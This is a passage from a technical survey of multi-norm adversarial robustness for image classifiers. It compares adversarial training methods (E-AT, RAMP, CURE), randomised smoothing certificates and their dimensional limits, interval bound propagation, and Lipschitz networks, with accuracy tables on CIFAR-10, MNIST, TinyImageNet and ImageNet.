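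Jiang and Singh (2024) found in *RAMP* that E-AT quickly destroys some of a network's initial l_infinity robustness. Their method attacks each picture in both norms and trains on the more damaging result. It also penalises differences between the network's predictions on the two altered pictures, but only when the network still classifies the picture correctly under the attack it already resisted. Finally, it combines the adversarial training update with the parts of an ordinary update that point in a similar direction.

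The table gives union accuracies in percent. Jiang and Singh retrained or retested E-AT on all test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Network | E-AT, as first reported | E-AT, in Jiang and Singh's test | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70-layer wide residual network | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50-layer residual network | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |
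| ImageNet, 50-layer residual network | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |

RAMP beats E-AT in every row of Jiang and Singh's own test, but it has no advantage over the figures first reported for E-AT on either 50-layer network. The two E-AT columns may differ because of the attacks, the test images or the training runs. For an 18-layer network trained from random weights, RAMP's best result was 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for MAX, and each figure varied by about 0.6 to 0.7 points between runs.

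### The hull as a heuristic

E-AT does not enforce the hull theorem's condition on hyperplanes, and nobody checked whether the condition held. The 18-layer networks that Croce and Hein trained from random weights could not satisfy it, because their activation function, softplus, is smooth and so the networks had no linear regions. Croce and Hein presented the extension to deep networks as a conjecture and tested it with attacks.

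Their best evidence comes from varying the two training radii while keeping their geometric mean at about 0.62. The radius of the largest l_2 ball inside the hull then stayed almost constant, while that of the largest one inside the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. At each l_2 attack size, the networks had similar accuracy, as expected from the nearly constant hull radius. During MAX training, the l_2 attack was also almost never the most damaging of the three.

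Some of this l_2 robustness has little to do with combining the norms. At an l_2 radius of 0.5, a network trained only on l_1 attacks kept an accuracy of 64.9%, compared with 66.4% for E-AT and 68.7% for training on l_2 attacks. The l_1 ball of radius 12 used to train that network contains an l_2 ball of radius only 0.217, so the network was robust at more than twice the l_2 radius its training fully covered.

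Jiang and Singh tested settings where the hull's l_2 radius is smaller than the target, so the hull does not justify skipping l_2 training. When they raised the target l_2 radius to 1.5, E-AT trained from random weights kept 25.5% accuracy in l_2, while MAX kept 35.7%. They also returned the l_2 target to 0.5 and lowered the l_infinity radius to 2/255, which makes the hull's l_2 radius about 0.31. In that setting, E-AT did slightly better than MAX in l_2, at 64.1% against 63.6%. The hull radius is therefore only a rough guide to when a network needs l_2 training.

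Training on the pair of extreme norms has remained in use. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) used l_1 and l_infinity attacks to compare optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. *S2O* (2026) added a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to Jiang and Singh's method, and claimed the best union accuracy at both of their alternative sets of radii. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each picture to a suitable mixture of expert networks. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

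Robustness in l_infinity alone is still a poor substitute for robustness in several norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their worst accuracy across several norms was on average 23.5 points below their accuracy in l_infinity. Models trained in l_infinity were consistently weakest in l_1.

None of these accuracies is proven. MMR-Universal's 35.4% on CIFAR-10 is proven, but at much smaller radii, so it cannot be ranked against them.

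### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave an l_2 certificate that works with any network. It applies to a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original network would choose most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the picture. The certificate depends only on how often the network chooses each class under this noise, so calculating it doesn't require analysing the network's layers or hidden units.

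Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a network on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel.
2. Make n noisy copies of the test picture, run the network on each, and count the votes for the most common class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of that class. The usual settings are n = 100,000 and a confidence level of 99.9%.
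4. If p is above 0.5, certify the l_2 radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise, abstain.

If σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound p is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29, and the certified radius is about 1.15. If 90,000 votes agree, the radius falls to about 0.63.

The formula comes from finding the worst network that could have produced the same vote. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all sets of inputs that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this move is a half-space with its flat side facing the direction of the move. The noise along that direction is normally distributed, so the share left in the half-space is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This share stays above one half while r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The bound depends on the move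 only through its Euclidean length, so the certified set is an l_2 ball.

This certificate is weaker than one from a deterministic verifier because it relies on a sample of votes, which can be unrepresentative. At a confidence level of 99.9%, each picture has up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, so 10,000 pictures could produce about ten false certificates on average. The certificate also does not cover the original network without the vote.

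More votes allow larger radii, but the gains shrink quickly. Even if every vote agrees, the largest certifiable radius is about 2.46σ with 1,000 votes, 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.83σ with ten million. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer votes, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that it still takes hundreds to thousands of network runs, too many for real-time use.

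### From one l_2 certificate to three norms

An l_2 ball of radius r contains the l_1 ball of radius r and the l_infinity ball of radius r/√d. Any l_2 certificate, whether probabilistic or from one of the deterministic methods of 2024 to 2026, therefore implies certificates in the other two norms. On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55.4, an l_2 radius of 0.5 covers an l_infinity radius of 0.0090, or 2.3/255. An l_2 radius of 0.5 is therefore enough to cover the l_2 and l_infinity radii of MMR-Universal, but covering its l_1 radius of 2 requires an l_2 radius of 2.

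The table gives the l_2 radius needed to cover each ball, assuming ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Radii in l_1, l_2 and l_infinity | To cover l_1 | To cover l_2 | To cover l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MMR-Universal: 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal: 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, E-AT: 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, E-AT: 255, 2, 4/255 | 255 | 2 | 6.1 |

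Covering an l_1 ball takes a smaller l_2 radius if the attacker must keep pixel values between 0 and 1. No pixel can then change by more than 1, so the squared l_2 norm is at most the l_1 norm. An l_2 radius of √2, or about 1.41, therefore covers the valid perturbations in the l_1 ball of radius 2. For l_1 radii of 12 and 255, the corresponding l_2 radii are about 3.46 and 16.

Those radii are still large for smoothing. Nandi and colleagues tested a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, smoothed with Gaussian noise of σ = 1 and trained with an extra penalty that makes predictions consistent under noise. It classified 45.96% of the pictures correctly, and its average certified radius was 0.762, counting misclassified pictures as zero. So at most 22% of the pictures can have a certified radius of 3.46 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.762. E-AT's union accuracy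 at the corresponding radii was 51.2%, but this was measured only against attacks.

### A different noise for l_1

Gaussian noise is a poor choice for l_1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the l_1 radius certified with Gaussian noise cannot exceed the l_2 radius if only the vote is known. Uniform noise does better, with a certified l_1 radius of 2b·(p − 0.5) when the noise on each pixel lies between −b and b and the winning class has probability p.

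Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 43% of CIFAR-10 images at an l_1 radius of 2, and 47% to 48% with better training. MMR-Universal certified 36.6% at the same radius on a much smaller network, but its guarantees had no chance of error. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified up to 48% at that radius.

This noise can certify only very small radii in the other norms. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that it cannot certify an l_p radius of 2b/d^(1 − 1/p) or more, even if every vote agrees. Certifying an l_1 radius of 2 requires b to be above 2. On CIFAR-10 with b = 2, the limit is about 0.072 in l_2 and 0.33/255 in l_infinity, so even MMR-Universal's l_2 radius of 0.1 would require stronger noise.

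Nandi and colleagues therefore certified each picture twice, once with Gaussian noise and once with uniform noise. If both votes give the same class, their method takes the larger of the two radii in each norm. If one vote abstains, the method uses the other, and if the classes differ, it abstains. They trained the network on the sum of the two kinds of noise, with a penalty that keeps its predictions similar under either kind alone.

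The table gives average certified radii on the CIFAR-10 test set for networks with about the same accuracy on unattacked images. Each Gaussian figure applies to both l_1 and l_2.

| Accuracy without attack | Gaussian | Gaussian with consistency penalty | Both noises, l_1 | Both noises, l_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 45% | 0.492 | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.769 |
| About 60% | 0.527 | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.742 |
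| About 70% | 0.503 | 0.648 | 0.666 | 0.637 |
| About 75% | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.577 | 0.556 |

At all seven accuracy levels that Nandi and colleagues tested, the combination improved the l_1 radius by 3% to 8% over Gaussian noise with the consistency penalty, and hardly changed the l_2 radius. A network that used only uniform noise did much better in l_1, with an average radius of 0.967 at 75.2% accuracy, compared with 0.577 for the combination. They did not certify robustness in l_infinity.

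The merged radius is also a weaker guarantee than a radius from one vote, because an attacker within it may still make the combined classifier abstain, though not give a wrong answer. Suppose uniform noise certifies an l_1 radius of 1 and Gaussian noise only 0.4. A perturbation of l_1 size 0.8 cannot change the uniform vote but may change the Gaussian one. If it does, the two votes disagree and the combined classifier abstains.

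### Why smoothing weakens in l_infinity

Dividing the l_2 radius by √d gives a smaller l_infinity radius as images get larger. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the l_2 radius is about 1.9. This converts to an l_infinity radius of about 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 1.25/255 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Uniform noise does better than Gaussian noise in l_1, which raises the question of whether some other noise would do better in l_infinity.

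Kumar and colleagues proved that, for p above 2, the certifiable radius shrinks as the number of pixel values d grows, whatever independent noise is added to each pixel. They considered a network whose output depends only on the sum of all pixel values. Independent noise of standard deviation σ gives this sum a standard deviation of σ·√d. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε in the same direction, the sum moves by d·ε, so an ε of the order of σ/√d is enough to change the vote. The l_p norm of this perturbation is ε·d^(1/p), or about σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p). A certificate based only on votes has to hold for every network that could have produced them, including this one, so its radius cannot exceed this order. Gaussian noise already achieves the same dependence on d, so other independent noise can improve the radius only by a constant factor.

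Yang and colleagues extended the limit to every noise distribution, including ones that change with the picture. When p is above 2 and d is large, no method that uses only the vote probabilities can certify a useful share of pictures beyond an l_p radius on the order of d^(1/p − 1/2). Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) calculated how strong the noise must be in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify l_infinity Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. For a fixed l_infinity radius and a fixed gap between the two highest class scores, the standard deviation of the noise on almost every pixel must grow at least in proportion to √d. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the picture.

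These theorems leave open whether large networks can be robust in l_infinity, and whether a method that uses more than the votes could prove that they are.

Kumar and colleagues note that l_2 certificates do not suffer from this dependence on d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the l_2 radius with a factor of 5/√d, which is compatible with their claim if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ on each pixel. The other factor in the bound is the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise, and the typical length of this noise is about σ·√d. The two factors of √d therefore cancel and leave a limit of roughly 5σ. The l_2 radius shrinks with d only if the noise on each pixel has to become weaker as pictures get larger.

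## 2024 to 2026: interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size, but its certificates depend on sampled votes. Between 2024 and 2026, two other approaches gave deterministic certificates for networks deeper than MMR-Universal's small ones. One trains a network on interval bounds in two norms and then certifies it in three. The other limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, which gives l_2 certificates for models with over a billion parameters.

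Jiang, Cheung and Singh took the first approach in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, which they posted online in 2024 and revised in April 2026. Their method, CURE ("Certified training for Union RobustnEss"), uses neither linear regions nor the convex hull of two balls.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a box through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the input box has centre c and half-widths r. An affine layer with weights W and offsets b turns it into a box with centre W·c + b and half-widths |W|·r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on both ends of every interval. If the lower bound l_y on the true class's score ends up above the upper bound u_i of every rival i, the decision is safe on the whole input box. Training can minimise the loss

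ln(1 + Σ exp(u_i − l_y)),

where the sum runs over the rival classes.

In the first version of the two-unit network, an l_infinity radius of 0.2 around (1, 1) puts the first unit's input between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second's between 1.4 and 2.6. IBP therefore gives a margin of at least 0.6 + 0.5 · 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.1. The true minimum is 0.3, because the first unit's input is lowest when x_2 falls and the second's when x_2 rises, so they can't both be at their lowest at once. IBP stops certifying at a radius of about 0.23, although the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.32.

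### Small boxes around adversarial points

SABR, a training method by Müller and colleagues that CURE builds on, avoids much of this looseness by propagating a smaller box. The box has half-width τ = λ·ε, where ε is the radius of the l_infinity ball and λ is a chosen fraction. SABR searches for an adversarial example within ε − τ of the picture and centres the box on that point.

In the two-unit example, this gives a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.2λ on the margin. The bound is 0.1 at λ = 1, which is plain IBP, and 0.28 at λ = 0.1, which is close to the true minimum. But the small box covers only part of the ball, and the attack may have missed the worst point, so the bound is then only a training target. As with MMR, a separate verifier has to supply the proof.

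For l_infinity on CIFAR-10, Jiang, Cheung and Singh used λ = 0.7 at a radius of 8/255 and λ = 0.1 at 2/255. For l_2, they searched with an l_2 attack but still propagated an l_infinity box, which they list as a limitation because it makes the bounds less precise. A box containing the whole l_2 ball of radius 0.5 would let every pixel change by 0.5 at once, enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. They therefore set λ to 0.00001 for l_2, which makes the box's half-width at most 0.000005 at a radius of 0.5.

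A box that small is almost a point, so the l_2 part of the loss is close to adversarial training unless the layers enlarge the box enormously. Yet in CURE's comparison, training with this loss led to certificates for 56.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an l_2 radius of 0.5, against 10.2% for training on PGD attacks. CURE also uses special initial weights, a regulariser during warm-up and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

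### Combining the two norms

CURE trains on l_infinity and l_2, and never on l_1. It has three basic ways of combining the losses:

- Joint adds the l_infinity loss and the l_2 loss for every picture, with equal weights.
- Max uses whichever of the two losses is larger for each picture.
- Random splits each batch into two halves and trains one half on each norm, which roughly halves the cost of attacks and bounds.

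Two further techniques start from the fact that the union error equals the robust error in the weaker norm plus the share of pictures that are safe in that norm but not in the other. Jiang, Cheung and Singh call this share the alignment error. It is zero if the same pictures are vulnerable in both norms, and the union error is 100% if every picture is vulnerable in exactly one norm.

Bound alignment is meant to reduce that second term. For each picture, it computes the differences u_i − l_y in both norms and converts each list into a probability distribution with softmax. It then penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ. The penalty applies only to pictures that interval bounds already certify in one chosen norm, so the network learns to treat them similarly in the other.

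A theorem in the paper bounds the union error by a term of this kind, but the last step of its proof replaces the images that are robust in the chosen norm with the smaller set that IBP can certify, without accounting for the robust images that IBP can't certify. The theorem therefore motivates the penalty but doesn't fully justify it, and the experiments have to show whether alignment helps.

Gradient projection, which comes from RAMP, combines ordinary training with certified training. It runs one epoch of each from the same starting weights, then measures the cosine similarity between the two updates for each layer. If the similarity is positive, it multiplies the ordinary update by it and averages the result with the certified update. Otherwise, it discards the ordinary update for that layer.

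CURE-Scratch starts from random weights and uses the Max loss with both techniques. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 414 seconds on one GPU, so a run of 180 epochs would take roughly 20 hours. CURE-Finetune starts from a network trained for l_infinity and trains it for a fifth as many epochs, using bound alignment to keep it from losing its l_infinity certificates.

### Certified accuracy in three norms

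Jiang, Cheung and Singh trained a seven-layer convolutional network on each data set. They certified the networks in l_1, l_2 and l_infinity with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that passes linear bounds through the network and, where these fail, splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. They checked 1,000 test images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 170 on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes.

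Each cell gives the accuracy without an attack and the certified accuracy for the union, both in percent. The radii are in the order l_1, l_2, l_infinity.

| Training | MNIST: 2, 1, 0.3 | CIFAR-10: 1, 0.5, 8/255 | TinyImageNet: 72/255, 36/255, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only (SABR) | 98.7 / 38.5 | 51.8 / 3.5 | 28.3 / 12.9 |
| l_2 only | 99.4 / 0.0 | 78.6 / 0.0 | 36.2 / 2.9 |
| Joint | 98.7 / 50.3 | 51.3 / 21.4 | 30.2 / 18.8 |
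| Max | 98.7 / 46.5 | 51.5 / 16.8 | 29.6 / 18.2 |
| Random | 98.7 / 50.3 | 53.0 / 24.0 | 30.5 / 23.5 |
| CURE-Finetune | 98.5 / 63.2 | 40.2 / 29.3 | 28.1 / 16.6 |
| CURE-Scratch | 98.0 / 70.5 | 49.5 / 26.3 | 29.7 / 22.4 |

Training in both norms helped on every data set. The best versions beat l_infinity training by 32.0 points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet. The abstract presents these gains as if they were accuracies. The MNIST results for Joint and Random are identical in every norm, which may be a copying error.

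The order of the variants is less certain. On TinyImageNet, Random leads CURE-Scratch by two images out of 170. On CIFAR-10, CURE-Finetune has the best union accuracy, but its accuracy without an attack is nine points lower than CURE-Scratch's. Bound alignment raised Max's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.8% to 23.6%, and gradient projection raised it to 26.3%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 51.5% to 49.5%.

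On MNIST, CURE-Scratch is weakest in l_1, with a certified accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 89.4% in l_infinity and 85.9% in l_2. The l_1 figure is barely above the 70.5% for the union. The training doesn't cover the tips of the l_1 ball, either directly or through a convex hull. On CIFAR-10, for example, a single pixel can change by 1 within the l_1 ball, but the hull of the l_2 and l_infinity balls reaches only 0.5 in that direction. Jiang, Cheung and Singh explain that certified training in l_1 would need considerable extra engineering because its bounds are looser, its verification takes more computation and its tools are less mature.

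They also checked whether the balls are distinct enough to need separate training. On an ordinary MNIST network, all 9,984 l_infinity attacks with a radius of 0.1 ended outside the l_2 ball of radius 0.5, and 98.95% of the l_2 attacks ended outside the l_infinity ball. In contrast, Croce and Hein had found that every successful l_2 attack on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 lay inside the l_infinity ball. The larger l_2 radius may explain the difference, but the new test probably also counts attacks that failed, because 9,984 is 39 full batches of 256 images and an ordinary network would be unlikely to fail on all of them.

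Certified training in two norms also raised certified accuracy against some changes that no l_p ball describes well. On CIFAR-10, the average certified accuracy against rotations, shears and similar changes was 28.1% after l_infinity training, 32.9% for CURE-Scratch and 34.9% for Joint. For square patches of 2 × 2 pixels, l_infinity training had no certificates, while Random reached 16.0% and CURE-Scratch 10.1%. Training for geometric changes helped less against l_p perturbations. The best network trained this way had a union accuracy of 21.5% at the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, compared with 61.2% for CURE-Scratch.

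CURE's certificates cover only image networks of moderate size. Jiang, Cheung and Singh applied CURE training to BERT, a language model, but they considered full certification infeasible at that scale and instead tested the model with two word-substitution attacks.

### CURE and MMR-Universal

Jiang, Cheung and Singh say that CURE is, to the best of their knowledge, "the first deterministic framework for multi-norm certified robustness" and that it is compatible with diverse architectures. They cite Croce and Hein's later work on fine-tuning but not the 2020 paper on MMR-Universal, which had already trained networks for several norms and certified the union deterministically. They can still claim to be the first to do this with interval-based training, and their experiments go beyond the data sets and networks of the earlier work.

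On MNIST, CURE-Scratch has a certified union accuracy of 97.5% at radii of 1 in l_1, 0.5 in l_2 and 0.1 in l_infinity. MMR-Universal certified 79.2% with the same l_1 and l_infinity radii but a smaller l_2 radius of 0.3, which makes the attacker weaker. Both figures come from 1,000 test pictures. Without an attack, accuracy is 99.2% for CURE-Scratch and 97.0% for MMR-Universal.

At least 9.9 points of the 18.3-point gain must come from the network and its training, because even a perfect verifier could have certified at most 87.6% of the images for MMR-Universal.

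Most of the improvement, however, doesn't come from training in several norms. The network that Jiang, Cheung and Singh trained with SABR for l_infinity alone has a union accuracy of 94.9% at the same radii, and an l_1 accuracy of 95.0%. In Croce and Hein's experiments, networks trained for l_infinity had no l_1 certificates on MNIST. The training method, architecture and verifier have all changed since then, and no experiment separates their effects. Running α,β-CROWN on the released MMR-Universal networks would at least isolate the verifier's effect.

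On CIFAR-10, neither method's set of perturbations contains the other's. The table compares certified accuracies norm by norm, using CURE-Scratch at its smaller radii.

| Norm | MMR-Universal | CURE-Scratch |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 36.6% at 2 | 74.6% at 0.5 |
| l_2 | 46.4% at 0.1 | 67.7% at 0.25 |
| l_infinity | 36.2% at 2/255 | 61.2% at 2/255 |
| Union | 35.4% | 61.2% |

CURE is clearly ahead in l_infinity, where the radii are equal, and in l_2, where its radius is larger. In l_1 its radius is only a quarter as large, so the comparison is not very informative.

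Training in two norms made little difference at these smaller CIFAR-10 radii. SABR trained for l_infinity alone had a union accuracy of 60.3%, 0.9 percentage points below CURE-Scratch. On CIFAR-100, the gain at the same radii was much larger, from 14.8% to 30.4%.

### A certificate from one number

Lipschitz networks avoid the need for a verifier. Let F(x) be the list of class scores. F is L-Lipschitz in l_p if, for all inputs x and x',

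‖F(x') − F(x)‖_p ≤ L·‖x' − x‖_p.

Suppose the network predicts class y. A perturbation δ can change the difference between the scores of y and a rival by at most 2^(1/q)·L·‖δ‖_p, by Hölder's inequality. The decision is therefore safe up to the l_p radius

(F_y(x) − max F_j(x)) / (2^(1/q)·L), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where the maximum runs over the rivals. In l_2 the denominator is √2·L. If L is 1 and the top score leads by 0.71, the certified l_2 radius is about 0.5. As Brau and colleagues emphasise, one forward pass is enough to compute it.

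The formula resembles the decision distance of MMR, since both divide the lead of the predicted class by a slope. MMR uses the slope in one linear region, while the Lipschitz certificate uses an upper bound on the slope everywhere. The certificate therefore does not need the distance to the region's boundary, and it holds even if units switch inside the ball.

Finding a small L is difficult. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. This product can be far too large. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 in l_2. Their product is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. After ordinary training, such overestimates multiply from layer to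 layer and make the certificates useless.

Most Lipschitz networks therefore give each layer a constant of 1. An orthogonal matrix (WᵀW = I) preserves Euclidean length, and ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. Stacking such layers gives a network with L = 1 at any depth.

This works only for the norm in which the layers were designed. A rotation by 45 degrees is orthogonal, but it turns (1, 1) into (√2, 0), so the l_infinity norm grows from 1 to 1.41. Applying the product rule in l_infinity to many such layers could give a very large constant. Certifying in l_2 and converting once at the input is usually better, since the conversion loses at most a factor of √d.

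A network with L = 1 can still have tiny certificates if its scores are close together. Training must also widen the lead M = F_y − max F_j. One common loss is

max(0, √2·L·ε − M),

which disappears once the picture has a certificate of radius ε. Dividing it by √2·L·ε gives max(0, 1 − C/ε), where C is the certified radius. This is the decision term of MMR with a different distance, and the boundary term has gone.

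Randomised smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed class probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, regardless of the original network.

### Lipschitz networks with a billion parameters

In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the weights orthogonal. The first adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖², which pulls the weights towards orthogonality, though they may not reach it. The second, a parameterisation, learns an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it into an orthogonal one, for example with the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). Training must then compute the conversion and its gradient for every layer at every step. The third moves the weights along the curved surface of orthogonal matrices, so they stay orthogonal throughout training.

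Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this third way to train Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. That is roughly 5,000 to 9,000 times as many parameters as the small MMR-Universal network for CIFAR-10, which has about 215,000, calculated from its layer sizes.

No known update rule of this kind works directly on the weights of a convolution. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with two simpler operations. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at each pixel, and a shift moves values to neighbouring pixels. The shift only rearranges the values, so it preserves their Euclidean length. After many layers, each output depends on a large part of the image.

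Hu and colleagues report state-of-the-art ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, they improve certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at an l_2 radius of 1. The closest predecessor in the tutorial is BRONet (2025), which combines a parameterisation with a loss that stops rewarding an image's margin once it is large enough. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) still consider Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing the two leading approaches in l_2.

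Extra training data also contributes to these gains. Brau and colleagues cite work in which adding generated images to the training set raised certified accuracy by up to 8%, and a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

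A deterministic certificate is also only as reliable as the Lipschitz constant used to compute it. Luo and colleagues show that the exact constant of the sigmoid function is 1/4, though earlier work had used 1. An overestimate like this makes certificates smaller than necessary but keeps them valid. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and makes the certificate false.

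Such errors have occurred in practice. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at an l_2 radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. LipNeXt trains with reduced numerical precision to save computation, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process.

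### One l_2 certificate instead of three

A single l_2 certificate covers the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity balls if its radius is at least the largest of ε_1, ε_2 and √d·ε_infinity, by the conversion rule used for smoothing. The table applies this condition to CURE's settings.

| Radii in l_1, l_2 and l_infinity | l_2 radius that covers all three | CURE's best union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 0.5 | 61.2% |
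| CIFAR-10: 1, 0.5, 8/255 | 1.74 | 29.3% |
| TinyImageNet: 72/255, 36/255, 1/255 | 0.435 | 23.5% |
| MNIST: 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.8 | 97.5% |
| MNIST: 2, 1, 0.3 | 8.4 | 70.5% |

For the smaller CIFAR-10 setting, CURE-Scratch can be compared with published l_2 results by calculation, though this is not a controlled experiment. CURE's l_2 training certified 56.6% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5. Those pictures are safe in all three balls, so that network's union accuracy is at least 56.6%. A 2023 Lipschitz network by Hu, Leino and others reached 52.2% at the same radius. CURE-Scratch's union accuracy is 4.6 points above the first figure and 9.0 points above the second.

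The first gap is much smaller than it appears in CURE's table for this setting. The l_2-trained network there has a union accuracy of only 5.8% because Jiang, Cheung and Singh trained it for an l_2 radius of 0.25 and tested l_infinity directly. That radius covers l_infinity perturbations of only about 1.15/255. Training for 0.5 closes most of the gap without any l_infinity loss. The remaining 4.6 points are about twice the standard error of the difference, treating the two networks' samples of 1,000 images each as independent.

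The single certificate also proves more than the union accuracy does. It covers l_2 perturbations of up to 0.5, twice CURE's l_2 radius, and gives a guarantee for every other p without another verification run. The 52.2% is an old benchmark, since LipNeXt claims better results on CIFAR-10 than earlier Lipschitz models. A network that certified more than 61.2% at an l_2 radius of 0.5 would make CURE's multi-norm training unnecessary in this setting.

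On TinyImageNet the corresponding threshold is 23.5% at a radius of 0.435. CURE's l_2 network certified 30.6%, but at a radius of 0.141, which covers only about a third of the l_infinity radius, so this result cannot settle the comparison. A small difference would mean little anyway, because CURE was tested on 170 images.

At larger l_infinity radii, separate certificates have a clear advantage. The larger CIFAR-10 setting needs an l_2 radius of 1.74 only because of the l_infinity ball; the other two balls need no more than 1. On MNIST, the l_infinity ball raises the required radius from 1 to 2.8, although CURE certifies nearly every digit there. Converting l_2 certificates can still compete with methods designed for l_infinity. Zhang and colleagues credit earlier work with achieving state-of-the-art certified l_infinity robustness from smoothed l_2 certificates.

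Hu and colleagues report their gain at an l_2 radius of 1. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, that radius covers only l_infinity changes of up to about 0.66/255, less than one step on the 0 to 255 colour scale.
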